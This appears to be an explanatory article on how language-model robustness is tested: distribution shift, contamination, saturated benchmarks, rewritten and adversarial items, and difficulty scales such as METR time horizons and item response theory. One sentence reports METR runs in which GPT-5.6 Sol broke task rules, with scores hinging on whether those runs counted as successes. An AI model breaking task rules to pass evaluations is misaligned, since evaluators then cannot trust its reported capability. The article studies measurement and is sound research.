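# Harder and Adversarially Rewritten Benchmarks as Robustness Tests for Language Models

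## Robustness, distribution shift and benchmarks

Robustness is a machine learning model's ability to keep performing correctly when its input changes in a way that should not matter, or comes from a different source than its training data. The usual evidence of robustness in a large language model (a program that learns from a very large body of text and answers questions by generating text) is its accuracy before and after a change. In older tests, researchers trained a model on one collection of texts and tested it on another. Tests of current language models more often use harder problems, rewritten versions of familiar problems, or problems that some model has already got wrong. Accuracy can fall after any of these changes, but what the fall means depends on the change.

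### Benchmarks and items

A benchmark is a set of questions and a rule for scoring the answers. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, describe it as a task and a metric that together stand for some phenomenon of interest. Their example is GSM8K, a widely used collection of grade-school math word problems. The phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to give short answers to the problems, and the metric is an exact match with the correct answer. An item is one question with its correct answer, and accuracy is the share of items the model gets right.

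GSM8K's problems matter only as a sample of the much larger set of word problems that could have served equally well, and a score is useful to the extent that it predicts performance on that set. Chance makes the prediction less precise, especially on small tests. A model that would solve 80% of all such problems will usually score between 72% and 88% on a test of 100 items, and between 79% and 81% on a test of 10,000. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 articles introducing benchmarks and found that only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results. The choice of items also limits what a score can predict. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics competition that forbids calculators. Its setters choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a good score does not predict how well a model will handle larger numbers.

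### Testing on the same source and on another

A developer building a sentiment classifier, a model that labels reviews positive or negative, might collect several thousand labelled film reviews, shuffle them, train the model on most of them and test it on the rest. Apart from chance differences, the two portions share a distribution, meaning they have the same mix of topics, lengths and vocabulary, and the same relation between words and labels. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses P_tr(X, Y) for the joint distribution of inputs X and correct outputs Y in training, and P_te(X, Y) for the one in testing. The test is in-distribution if the two are equal and out-of-distribution if they differ. Such a difference is called a distribution shift, and it occurs when, for example, the film-review classifier has to label reviews of kitchen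 appliances.

An in-distribution test cannot show whether a model has learned a rule that works only on its training source, because the rule also works on held-out data from that source. *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Neural NLP Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes a well-known case from natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. The people who wrote the examples often produced contradictions by negating the first sentence, so models learned to treat words such as "no" and "never" as signs of contradiction. Sentences from another source might expose this mistake, but more examples from the same writers would not.

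The size of the problem is a difference of two accuracies:

gap = accuracy on in-distribution test data − accuracy on out-of-distribution test data

*Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of evaluation methods, still lists this gap among the metrics for language models. A recent instance comes from Kannangara and Dutta (2026), in *Do Student LLMs Inherit OOD Robustness?*, who trained a small language model of about 71 million parameters to imitate a larger one. For sentiment they used SST-2, a set of short film reviews by experts that *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness* (2020) had earlier paired with longer amateur reviews for the same purpose. With the standard imitation method the small model scored 92.73% on film reviews, 91.39% on reviews from the site Yelp and 87.29% on customer reviews of products. The gaps are 1.34 and 5.44 percentage points.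 On question answering the same procedure gave a far larger one: from 70.64 on SQuAD-v2, the training source, to 28.23 on a collection called Natural Questions. (Those two figures are F1 scores, which give partial credit for answers that overlap with the correct one.)

The gap between a model's scores on two benchmarks can close because the lower score rises or because the higher one falls, and the size of the gap doesn't show which happened. Kannangara and Dutta's training method raised the Natural Questions score by almost 24 points, to 52.06, and cut the score on SQuAD-v2, the in-distribution benchmark, to 51.40. This closed the gap, but nearly half of the change came from the drop on SQuAD-v2. Anyone who reports a gap should therefore report both scores.

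This design was informative because the experimenter knew which labelled examples the model had trained on, and only the source of the text changed. The task stayed the same, so a "positive" label meant the same thing in both collections. *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models* (2020) shows how much work this control could take. It studied SQuAD, a benchmark of questions about Wikipedia passages. The researchers ran one collection procedure on four bodies of text (Wikipedia, the New York Times, Reddit posts and Amazon product reviews) and obtained between about 7,900 and 10,100 questions from each. They took the Wikipedia text from around June 2016, when the original benchmark appeared, so that changes in the language over time would not affect the results. The new Wikipedia set works as a control, since a drop in scores on it cannot come from a change of source.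 Such control is rarely possible with large language models, because vendors often do not disclose their training data and, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes, the line between familiar and unfamiliar data blurs as the training data grow.

### When the second source is also harder

Even the classic gap did not measure robustness alone. Product reviews might be harder to classify than film reviews for any model, even one trained on product reviews. *Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts* (Calderon, Porat and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a hypothetical model that is trained on source A and scores 90 on A but 75 on each of sources B and C. Interpreting the 15-point drop requires knowing how the same model would have scored on the target source if it had been trained there, and most studies don't collect that score.

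| | Target B | Target C |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on A, tested on A | 90 | 90 |
| Trained on A, tested on the target | 75 | 75 |
| Trained on the target, tested on the target | 80 | 70 |
| Source drop (first row minus second) | 15 | 15 |
| Target drop (third row minus second) | 5 | −5 |
| Difference in difficulty (first row minus third) | 10 | 20 |

The source drop is the gap defined above, and it always equals the target drop plus the difference in difficulty. For B, two thirds of the source drop reflects a harder source. For C, all of it does, and the model trained elsewhere outperforms the one trained on C. "Harder" here means only harder for this kind of model with this much training data.

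Calderon and colleagues then measured more than 14,000 such shifts across 21 models and seven tasks. A move to a harder source could often explain a large source drop, but how often depended on the task. Among models trained in the ordinary way, differences in difficulty accounted for 96% of the variation in source drops in question generation, 83% in natural language inference, and only 34% in sentiment analysis. Difficulty therefore confounds the classic gap less in sentiment tasks, such as the film-review example, than in the other two.

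One remedy is to hold the test data fixed and vary the training data. *WILDS* (2020), a collection of datasets with naturally occurring shifts, does this where possible. One of its tasks is to find wheat heads in photographs of fields, with training and test pictures from different parts of the world. Farmers in some regions plant wheat more densely, which makes the heads harder to tell apart, so simply comparing scores between regions would overstate the effect of the shift. *WILDS* instead compares two models on the same test fields. The model trained only on the original regions scored 49.6%, and the one whose training pictures included some from the test regions scored 63.3%. Because both models were tested on the same pictures, the 13.7-point difference cannot come from some pictures being harder.

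The same check can also show that an apparent robustness problem has another cause. WILDS examines records of police stops in New York, where the task was to predict whether a pedestrian stopped on suspicion of carrying a weapon actually had one. Accuracy differed widely between racial groups and between locations, and the disparities remained even in models trained specifically on the groups and places with the worst results. WILDS attributes the disparities to noisier data for some groups, possibly because of biased policing, rather than to distribution shift. The check requires a second model trained on data from the target source, and hardly anyone can retrain a large language model to obtain one.

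Drawing a new test set from the original source does not guarantee equal difficulty either. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, rebuilt the test set of ImageNet, a standard benchmark for recognising objects in photographs. They took pictures from the same website and period and followed the original labelling instructions, but models still lost 11 to 14 points. Chance could not explain the loss, since 10,000 pictures leave an uncertainty of about one point. Years of tuning against the old test set were also an unlikely cause, because they would have hurt the newest models most, and the better models tended to lose less. Old accuracy closely predicted new accuracy, a regularity that the notion of effective robustness builds on. Recht and colleagues attributed the loss to slightly harder pictures. When they kept only the easiest candidates,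 the original accuracies returned almost exactly, so a small decision about which pictures to keep had changed the results by more than ten points.

### Three questions under one word

The review *A.I. Robustness* (2022) found that robustness is ill-defined and that different branches of machine learning approach it from different viewpoints. For language models, the term covers at least three questions, and a good answer to one does not settle the others.

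Rewritten benchmarks can test whether a model is stable under rewording. If "I did not enjoy this film" becomes "This film gave me no pleasure", the correct label stays the same and the model's label should too. Testers can measure this stability as consistency, the share of items on which the model gives the same answer to every version. They also need to measure accuracy, because a classifier that labels every review positive is perfectly consistent but useless. *Evaluating and Improving Robustness in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) accordingly keeps performance and consistency as separate terms in its formal definition. Exams written for people seldom ask one question in several phrasings, but Bean and colleagues recommend that benchmarks for language models do so, because these models are known to react to small variations in a prompt.

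Tests of transfer to a new source can compare only average scores, because the product reviews are not rewordings of the film reviews and cannot be paired with them. The question of unequal difficulty therefore matters most in these tests.

Another kind of robustness is resistance to inputs chosen to cause failure. A person or program searches for a change that breaks a particular model, for instance by swapping letters ("place" to "plcae") until the predicted label changes. Li and colleagues give the usual measures as the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts that succeed, and the number of queries the attacker needs. These describe something close to a worst case. A classifier could handle nearly all accidental typos and still fail on most reviews when an attacker chooses the typo.

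Papers do not consistently distinguish between adversarial changes, rephrased prompts and distribution shift. Zhang and colleagues count diverse phrasings of a prompt, as well as deliberate attacks, as tests of adversarial robustness, while Li and colleagues treat adversarial changes as a kind of distribution shift. The label on a result therefore doesn't reliably show what the researchers did, and a claim that a model is robust is incomplete without a description of the change tested.

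### Contamination, saturation and the newer designs

Contamination, the presence of test items or close copies of them in a model's training data, can make an ordinary benchmark score uninformative because the model may recall answers it is supposed to work out. In *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant*, Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues (2026) consider it nearly inevitable that models will train on some benchmark items at the present scale of training. Definitions differ in how close a copy has to be. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) counts paraphrases, translations and discussions derived from the items. *When Benchmarks Leak* (2026) also includes any training data drawn from roughly the same distribution as the test, such as the other random half of the same benchmark. Under that definition, ordinary in-distribution testing would count as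 contaminated, since it trains a model on one portion of a collection and tests it on the rest. The narrower definition, which covers only items and close copies, is more useful for judging a score.

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so high that it no longer separates them. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) requires both that the top models be statistically indistinguishable and that their scores be near the highest level the benchmark seems to permit. If the top models are bunched together well below that level, the paper calls this stagnation. Its index is exp(−R²), where R is the difference between the best and fifth-best scores divided by the standard error of that difference. A value near 1 means that the difference is small compared with its standard error.

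Akhtar and colleagues examined 60 language benchmarks and found that 29 were highly saturated by this index. That count depends heavily on their decision to replace the number of items with its square root, which keeps very large benchmarks from dominating but inflates the noise. If the best model scores 95% and the fifth-best 93% on 1,000 items, the index is about 0.89, or high saturation. With the full number of items it would be about 0.03. When they tested the effect of this choice, the ranking of benchmarks barely changed, but fewer than one in five benchmarks stayed in the same category. The ranking is therefore more reliable than the count of 29. Saturation may mean that models have mastered the task, but the benchmark can no longer show which of them is better.

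Akhtar and colleagues suggest harder items and adversarial data collection, among other remedies. Testers now often use these two designs, along with rewriting, in place of a second data source, and they can build any of the three without a list of the model's training data.

A difficulty ladder is a set of items ordered in levels from easy to hard by a stated measure, such as the number of steps in a solution. The tester compares accuracy across levels to find where it drops sharply.

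A rewrite turns an existing question (the base item) into a new version (the variant). A meaning-preserving rewrite asks the same thing in another form, while a solution-changing rewrite produces a question that looks similar but needs a different method. The result is the drop in accuracy from the base items to their variants.

Adversarial selection builds a test set from items that a particular model (the target model) gets wrong. The target model therefore scores low on that set at least partly because of how the items were chosen, regardless of its general ability.

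## Why a clean split is hard to draw for language models

Before turning to ladders, rewrites or adversarial selection, a tester has to decide whether the older comparison is possible. That comparison needs a known body of training data and a test set outside it. For most large language models the tester has neither, and even when both exist, the scores may be too high to show a gap.

### Training data that developers do not describe

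A large language model learns most of what it knows in pretraining, the first stage of training, in which it learns to predict text from an enormous collection, much of it from the web. This collection makes up all or most of the training distribution P_tr. Nobody can tell whether a test distribution differs from P_tr without knowing what the collection contains.

Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward?*, measured how much developers disclose about this stage. They checked the documentation of 41 releases from 17 model families against 24 requirements from the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores developers' openness. All 41 releases have downloadable weights, so the audit leaves out closed commercial models. The average release met 8.9 of the 24 requirements. The documents gave the size of the training data for 37 releases, but an adequate breakdown by domain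 for only three. None adequately described the overlap between the training data and the evaluation benchmarks. Anyone trying to draw a split needs the breakdown and the overlap far more than the size.

A report that fails a requirement may still disclose some relevant information. Some reports described how the developers had looked for test items from selected benchmarks, but Islam and Zaman gave no credit because the description did not cover all the relevant ones. A partial account still helps a tester who uses one of the benchmarks it covers. Later releases do not reliably disclose more. Between consecutive releases in the same family, the score fell 11 times, rose six times and stayed the same seven times. The report on the first Llama model named its data sources and their proportions, but later Llama reports give no equivalent list.

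The best candidates for a clean split are the 14 releases, such as those in the OLMo family, whose developers also share training code and substantial information about the data. These releases met 14 to 18 requirements, while the other 27 met one to ten. Only three of the 14 have adequate documentation of the mix of domains in their data, so a tester would often have to work out the mix from the data itself.

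### New sources that the model may already know

The classic design used film reviews and product reviews as separate sources for training and testing, but a pretrained model has very likely been trained on both. Yu and colleagues point out that a drop in performance on the "new" source then reflects the distance between the test data and all the data the model has learned from, including its pretraining data. The tester meant to measure the distance from only one training set. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, adds that a model can look robust merely because a benchmark resembles its pretraining data.

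The resulting error can shrink or widen the measured gap between two sources. Suppose a model would solve 70% of unseen items from source A and 60% of unseen items from source B, a true gap of 10 points. If it has memorised the answers to a third of the items from B, its score on B rises to about 73% and the gap disappears. If it has instead memorised the answers to a third of the items from A, its score on A rises to 80% and the gap doubles. A tester who sees only the two scores cannot tell these cases apart. One response is to rewrite known items.

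Some evidence suggests that pretraining matters more in such tests than the labelled training set. Yu and colleagues cite work that kept a pretrained network unchanged and trained only a simple final layer on top of it. On a number of out-of-distribution tasks, this beat both retraining the whole network and some algorithms designed for distribution shift. A good score on the second source may therefore reflect what the model learned in pretraining more than an ability to generalise from the first source.

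### One model for many tasks

A sentiment classifier is trained on examples of a single task. People prompt a single language model to label reviews, solve word problems and write code, so it is unclear which part of its training data should count as the source for film reviews. One candidate is the reviews in the pretraining text, most of which are not labeled "positive" or "negative". Another is the smaller set of requests and model answers that developers use after pretraining to teach the model to follow instructions (instruction tuning). The same test can be in-distribution relative to one of these and out-of-distribution relative to the other, so researchers have to specify which training stage they mean when they describe a split.

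*From Approximation to Emergence* defines a language-model benchmark as a distribution over prompts, formats, scoring rules and judges, so the distribution can change even when the questions stay the same. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) tested models on word problems using standard software that stopped each answer after 256 tokens (short pieces of text). Some models had not finished their reasoning by then, and the researchers raised the limit to 1,000. The software also took the last number in an answer as the result, so it could mark a correct answer wrong because of its format. Correcting a sample by hand did not change the paper's main findings, but a tester who skips such a check may mistake a formatting problem for a failure on new data.

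### Saturated benchmarks

If a tester finds a source that the model has never seen and the model scores 98% on it, the score on familiar data can be at most two points higher, so the test cannot show a large gap. This is now a practical problem even with very hard material. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the September 2026 announcement of the model, reports a score of 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems.

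Small benchmarks saturate sooner. GPQA Diamond has 198 graduate-level science questions. In April 2026, CodeSOTA, a site that tracks benchmark results, listed seven models with scores between 89% and 91.9%, a spread of about six questions. The best model got 16 questions wrong. With so few questions, chance alone can move a score of 92% by almost four points in either direction, so a comparison with a second set of 198 questions would not reveal a modest gap. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models, now lists GPQA Diamond as a legacy evaluation on its methodology page, *Intelligence Benchmarking*. One response to saturation is a difficulty ladder, to which testers can add harder levels as models improve.

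### How older robustness tests wore out

*Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness* (Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues, 2023) examined whether the field's usual tests were still informative. The study is now dated, since the models it trained had at most about 13 billion parameters and its judge was GPT-4. It remains useful because it documents several ways a robustness test can stop working.

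The researchers went through 177 papers from 2020 to 2022 and kept 101 pairs of training and test data. They trained 19 models on the training sets and added a few others that they mostly just prompted, for a total of more than 20. There were four kinds of test:

- data from other sources, together with "challenge sets" that researchers had designed to be difficult
- CheckList, a collection of simple checks of basic skills
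- contrast sets, which are groups of nearly identical items with different correct answers
- adversarial attacks

Fourteen of the out-of-domain pairs were uninformative because, in each, at least one trained model scored above 90% on its own source and lost no more than 3 points on the other. Most of the 14 involved film and product reviews. One model trained on the short film reviews of SST-2 scored 95.99% on other SST-2 reviews and 95.73% on Amazon reviews of appliances, beauty products and four other categories. Another pair was MNLI and SNLI, two natural language inference datasets.

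A pair counted as "uninformative" if even one of the 19 models did well on it, so a much weaker model can still show a gap, as Kannangara and Dutta's small sentiment model did on product reviews. Two equal scores also don't show why the strong model did well. It may have learned a rule that works for any review, or its pretraining data may have included many product reviews.

Almost all the pairs for recognising paraphrases and checking factual claims still produced large gaps, and no reading-comprehension model with an F1 score above 90 on one source scored similarly on another. On CheckList's simple checks, models that identified duplicate questions with more than 89% accuracy on the ordinary test set scored as low as 51%.

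On contrast sets, Flan-T5-11B's accuracy on the original items was much higher than the share of groups in which it got every item right. Some of that difference arises because getting a whole group right is harder than getting a single item right. A model that gets each item right 90% of the time, independently of the others, gets all the items in a group of four right only 66% of the time. A fair comparison has to account for this before attributing the rest of the difference to fragility.

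The adversarial evaluations were themselves fragile. The usual attack success rate counts items that a model first answers correctly and is then marked wrong on after an edit. Gupta and colleagues added two conditions: the edit must leave the correct answer unchanged, and it must get past a detector trained to recognise manipulated text. Under these conditions, the success rate of the TextFooler attack against GPT2-XL on natural language inference fell from 94.9% to 6%. This case is extreme because the detector was trained on TextFooler's edits. The success rate of DeepWordBug, an attack the detector was not trained on, still fell by an average of 51.5 percentage points on the same task.

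These falls combine two effects that a tester should separate. A detector is a defence, so the attacks it stops are evidence of how robust the protected system is, not the model alone. An edit that changes the correct answer is a fault in the test, because a model that changes its answer to match has made no mistake. On natural language inference, GPT-4 judged that about 40% of the edits from three of the five attacks changed the correct answer. The researchers estimated GPT-4's error rate at 10 to 20%, but a human judge also classed 35% of a sample of TextFooler's edits on this task as invalid. Many of the failures reported in the older literature were therefore probably not model errors.

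### Where a clean comparison is still possible

The most direct solution is to train a small model from scratch on text whose contents are known. Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, did this with TinyStories, a collection of simple stories written by GPT-4. They trained a 25-million-parameter model on 650 million single-character tokens. The stories should contain practically no typos, so text with typos is out-of-distribution for the model. The researchers put one typo into each of a growing share of the words and counted how many internal features became active. A feature here is a pattern of activity that a second network has learned to pick out, and that ideally corresponds to one concept. With a typo in every word, the model activated nearly 30% more features than on clean text.

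This count indicates how unusual an input is for the model, but not how many mistakes the model makes. To measure accuracy, Suresh and colleagues used larger models, for which they acknowledge that true out-of-distribution data are hard to define. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy fell from 66.7% to 51.0% when 5% of the words in the questions contained a typo. This is good evidence that the model is sensitive to typos, but not that it fails outside its training distribution, since a model trained on web text has presumably seen plenty of typos. Training a model from scratch allows a clean split, but a 25-million-parameter model trained on children's stories is a poor guide to how a commercial chatbot behaves. Training larger models from scratch takes far more computation, which is also Yu and colleagues' reservation about removing pretrained weights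 from robustness tests.

A second option is to use items that did not exist when training ended. OpenAI used ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software vulnerabilities into working attacks. GPT-6 Astra scored 100%, against 78.5% for an earlier model, but exposure to old vulnerabilities might have affected the results, so OpenAI built an internal version dated June–August 2026. New items rule out memorised answers if the developer reports accurately when training ended. But the test may still not be out-of-distribution, because new vulnerabilities may closely resemble old ones. New items can also enter later training data. Yu and colleagues note that this may happen to ObjectNet, a test set of photographs taken specially so that no model could have seen them.

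New items can also be harder or easier than the old ones, and Recht and colleagues' image classifiers scored more than ten points lower because of such a difference. Preventing this took a lot of work for GSM1k, which Zhang, Da and colleagues built in 2024 as a new counterpart to GSM8K. Human writers saw three GSM8K problems and wrote new ones with a set number of solution steps. Of 2,108 drafts, 1,419 remained after a second person solved them independently, and 1,375 of those passed a further quality audit. The researchers then discarded problems until the answer sizes matched those in GSM8K, which left 1,205.

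Three checks compared GSM1k with GSM8K, the benchmark it was written to match. People asked to pick the one GSM1k problem out of five were right 21.83% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. In 15 minutes, 14 people solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems and 4.36 GSM1k problems. Two models trained only on data from before GSM8K existed scored about the same on both sets. The timed test is weak evidence because, with so few people and standard deviations of about one problem, it could miss a moderate difference in difficulty. The older models are a useful control, but they were much weaker than the models under test.

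Accuracy fell by up to 8 points from GSM8K to GSM1k, and the Phi and Mistral families showed a drop at almost every size. Leading models of the time showed little or no drop, which is also evidence against GSM1k simply being harder. With two sets of about 1,200 items and accuracy near 80%, chance can produce a difference of roughly three points, so only the larger drops are informative for a single model. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8K tended to have larger drops (r² = 0.36), which is consistent with partial memorisation. But even models with large drops could solve new problems, such as Phi-2, which lost 6 points and still solved more than half of GSM1k.

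GSM1k imitates the source of GSM8K as closely as possible to restore a trustworthy in-distribution test. A lower score on GSM1k than on GSM8K suggests that the public score was inflated, but is little evidence of how a model handles a different kind of problem. Writing the problems took human labour, with 43% of drafts discarded. The researchers also had to withhold the problems, but promised to publish them by June 2025 at the latest, so a newer model's score on GSM1k no longer has the same protection against contamination.

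### Measuring the shift in real prompts

In the LENS study, *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) took English prompts from WildChat, a collection of real user conversations with OpenAI's models that records when and roughly where each prompt was sent. They built 192 settings in which the training prompts came from an earlier period, a different group of users or a different place than the test prompts. For each setting, they compared two fine-tuned copies of the same base model, one trained on the shifted prompts and the other, called the oracle, trained on prompts of the same kind as the test prompts.

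This design avoids the problem of undisclosed pretraining data. Both copies have the same pretraining and answer the same test prompts, so neither pretraining data nor prompt difficulty can by itself explain why one does better. The design applies to instruction tuning the same remedy that WILDS used for photographs of wheat. "In-distribution" here refers only to the tuning prompts.

Seegmiller and Preum also measured the size of each shift. Their main measure, MAUVE, scores how similar two collections of text are, from 0 (least similar) to 1 (most similar). Random samples of the prompts scored 0.96 against each other. GPT-4o then judged which copy had given the better answer.

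| What differed | MAUVE | Shifted model loses | Shifted model wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0.54 | 44% | 37% |
| User group | 0.61 | 88% | 2% |
| Place | 0.05 | 88% | 1% |

The remaining comparisons were mostly ties. The paper's main figure, an average loss rate of 73%, is a share of head-to-head comparisons, not a fall in accuracy. Two equally good models would also each lose some comparisons. For shifts in time, the model with older data lost 54% of the comparisons that had a winner, which is a small disadvantage.

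The results for user groups are harder to explain. These groups differed less than the time periods did, as measured by MAUVE, yet the shifted model almost never won. One possible reason is that some heavy users sent the same template repeatedly. The researchers kept identical prompts out of both sets, but an oracle trained on the same group may still have seen near copies of the test prompts, in which case part of its advantage would come from contamination. The study used 81 trained models and about 1,200 hours on a high-end graphics processor. Repeating it for another product would also require dated user logs and a model that the tester can fine-tune.

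### Matching the comparison to the claim

The right comparison depends on the claim, and several common claims need no split between training and test sources.

| Claim to be tested | Comparison it requires | Main cost or condition |
|---|---|---|
| The model does worse on a source outside its training data | The same model on both sources, plus a model trained on the second source to control for difficulty | Known training data, which usually means a small or fully open model |
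| A tuned model serves new users or later prompts less well | Two tunings of one base model, tested on the same prompts | Dated user logs and repeated training |
| Exposure has inflated a public benchmark score | Public items against unpublished new items of matched difficulty | Human writers, difficulty checks and secrecy |
| The model can solve problems it has not read | Items created after training ended; no second set is necessary | A reliable end date for training, and regular replacement of items |
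| The model's answers survive a change of wording | Base items against meaning-preserving rewrites | A check that each correct answer is still the same |
| The model has learned more than a familiar method | Base items against solution-changing rewrites | A check that the new items are not simply harder |
| The model's ability extends to harder problems | Accuracy at each level of a difficulty ladder | A defensible measure of difficulty |
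| An attacker can make the model fail | Accuracy before and after edits that leave the correct answer unchanged | Human review of the edits, and a separate result for any detector |

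## Choosing a scale of difficulty

A difficulty ladder needs a measure to order its items. Test builders have used experts' labels, the time skilled people take, the number of steps in a solution or the size of a puzzle, the effort of a conventional solving program, and the failure rates of language models. Only failure rates require running language models first. They track difficulty for models more closely than the other measures do, but they can make a claim about difficulty circular.

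### Expert labels

MATH, a collection of competition problems, rates each problem from 1 to 5 by how hard it is for people who enter such competitions. FrontierMath sorts its problems into four tiers. Labels like these are easy to assign, and an expert can consider things that are hard to measure, such as whether a solution depends on an unusual idea.

The labels only rank problems by difficulty. The step from level 1 to level 2 may be much smaller than the step from 4 to 5, and a level 5 problem in algebra may differ in difficulty from a level 5 problem in geometry. The labels also describe difficulty for people. GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect score on FrontierMath's top tier means that the top-tier label no longer marks problems that are hard for the best models.

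### Time taken by skilled people

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, orders tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity by how long they take a professional. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the nonprofit pays skilled people to attempt most of the tasks under roughly the same conditions as the AI agents. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, so successes in one hour and four hours give a length of two hours. METR then fits a curve that predicts a model's chance of success from task length. The length at which the curve crosses 50% is the model's 50% time horizon.

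A two-hour horizon means that a model is expected to succeed about half the time on tasks that take people two hours. The model itself usually works for less time, since agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete. Its chance of success also varies among tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest, so something other than length decided the outcome for most of these tasks.

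Readers can understand this scale's unit without knowing the tasks, and the unit does not depend on any model, but the timings are expensive and imprecise. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) report that METR had no valid measured time for 29% of its 228 tasks and used an expert's value instead. Leaving out failed human attempts also makes hard tasks look shorter than they are. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), ErnestScribbler estimated that counting the failures would raise the horizons by 28 to 47%. A systematic error as large as the usual variation between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The horizon's doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so the trend is more reliable than any single horizon.

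Scoring rules can matter even more. METR estimated 11.3 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol when it counted rule-breaking runs as failures and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes, according to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026).

METR published a new version of the scale in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026). Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites a report that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the length of tasks models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The update also includes tasks that depend on judgment. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR staff found none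 of the model-designed evaluations useful. A horizon measured on tasks with automatically checkable answers is therefore a poor guide to work that depends on judgment, even if that work takes a person the same amount of time.

### Steps and puzzle size

A benchmark builder who wants exact levels of difficulty can generate puzzles with a program and increase their size. The Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs one at a time between three pegs, needs at least 2^n − 1 moves for n discs, so three discs need 7 moves and ten need 1,023. Adding harder levels takes almost no work. For many kinds of puzzle, the program can also produce new items as needed, which reduces the risk of contamination.

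A step count measures how much work a solution takes, but not how hard the solution is to find. Multiplying two 20-digit numbers by hand takes 400 routine single-digit multiplications, while a three-line proof may depend on one idea that few people would have. For problems written in words, the count also depends on who wrote the solution, because one author may combine two operations that another writes separately.

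### Failure rates and item response theory

The simplest model-based measure of difficulty is the share of models that get an item wrong. It is misleading when different models have attempted different items, since an item that only strong models attempted will look easier than it is. Item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing, deals with this by estimating item difficulty and test-taker ability together.

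The data are a table with one row per model and one column per item, containing 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The one-parameter version, also called the Rasch model, gives each model an ability and each item a difficulty on the same scale:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

A model with ability 1 has a 73% chance of correctly answering an item of difficulty 0, since 1 / (1 + exp(−1)) is about 0.73. Its chance is 50% on an item of difficulty 1 and 27% on an item of difficulty 2. The formula uses only the difference between ability and difficulty, so adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty would not change any prediction. The analyst therefore has to fix the zero point, for instance by setting the average difficulty to 0.

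To fit the model, a program starts with trial values, calculates the probability of every result in the table, and adjusts the values until the whole table is as probable as possible. (Some versions also use prior assumptions about the values.) Suppose half the models that attempted item A solved it, and likewise for item B. If the models that attempted A all have ability 2 and those that attempted B all have ability 0, the estimated difficulties are 2 and 0, although the failure rates are equal. When every model has attempted every item, this version ranks the items by failure rate and adds only the spacing between them.

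The two-parameter version adds a discrimination parameter for each item, which sets how sharply the chance of success rises with ability:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−discrimination × (ability − difficulty)))

| | Ability −1 | Ability 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Item X: difficulty 0, discrimination 0.5 | 38% | 73% |
| Item Y: difficulty 0.5, discrimination 2 | 5% | 95% |

Item Y has the higher difficulty, but the stronger model is more likely to answer Y correctly than X. When items differ in discrimination, their order of difficulty may vary between models. A discrimination near or below zero means that strong models do no better on the item than weak ones, which often points to a wrong answer key or an ambiguous question.

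The difficulty estimates depend on which models supplied the data. If every model fails an item, the table shows only that its difficulty is above their range, so old results cannot rank the items that matter most for a new model. Shared gaps in training also affect the scale. If most of the models were trained on little geometry, geometry items will get high difficulty estimates, and a model trained on plenty of geometry will easily solve items at the top of the scale.

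Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, fitted the one-parameter model to public leaderboard results for six benchmarks, with 4,354 to 5,870 models per benchmark. They divided each benchmark into ten levels to study training on one level and testing on another. As a check, they tested models from the Qwen3 family, which were not used in the fit. Accuracy fell consistently as the levels got harder, so the scale carried over to at least one new family. They also describe earlier work that searched for a subset of models whose difficulty rankings best matched human judgments, so the choice of models can bring a scale closer to human difficulty. Some methods use such estimates to make new items. RIDE, for example, rewrites mathematics problems to make them harder for models.

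### Human measures against model difficulty

Kordi and colleagues compared their fitted difficulties with measures based on people or on the text of the problem. They used a rank correlation, which is 1 when two measures put the items in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. The number of reasoning steps had a correlation of 0.49 with model difficulty on GSM8K but −0.08 on MATH, so a step count that works on one mathematics benchmark may be useless on another. Answer length had a correlation of 0.56 on MATH but −0.28 on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU. On a set of school science questions, school grade, expert ratings and two classifications of the thinking required all had weak positive correlations with model difficulty.

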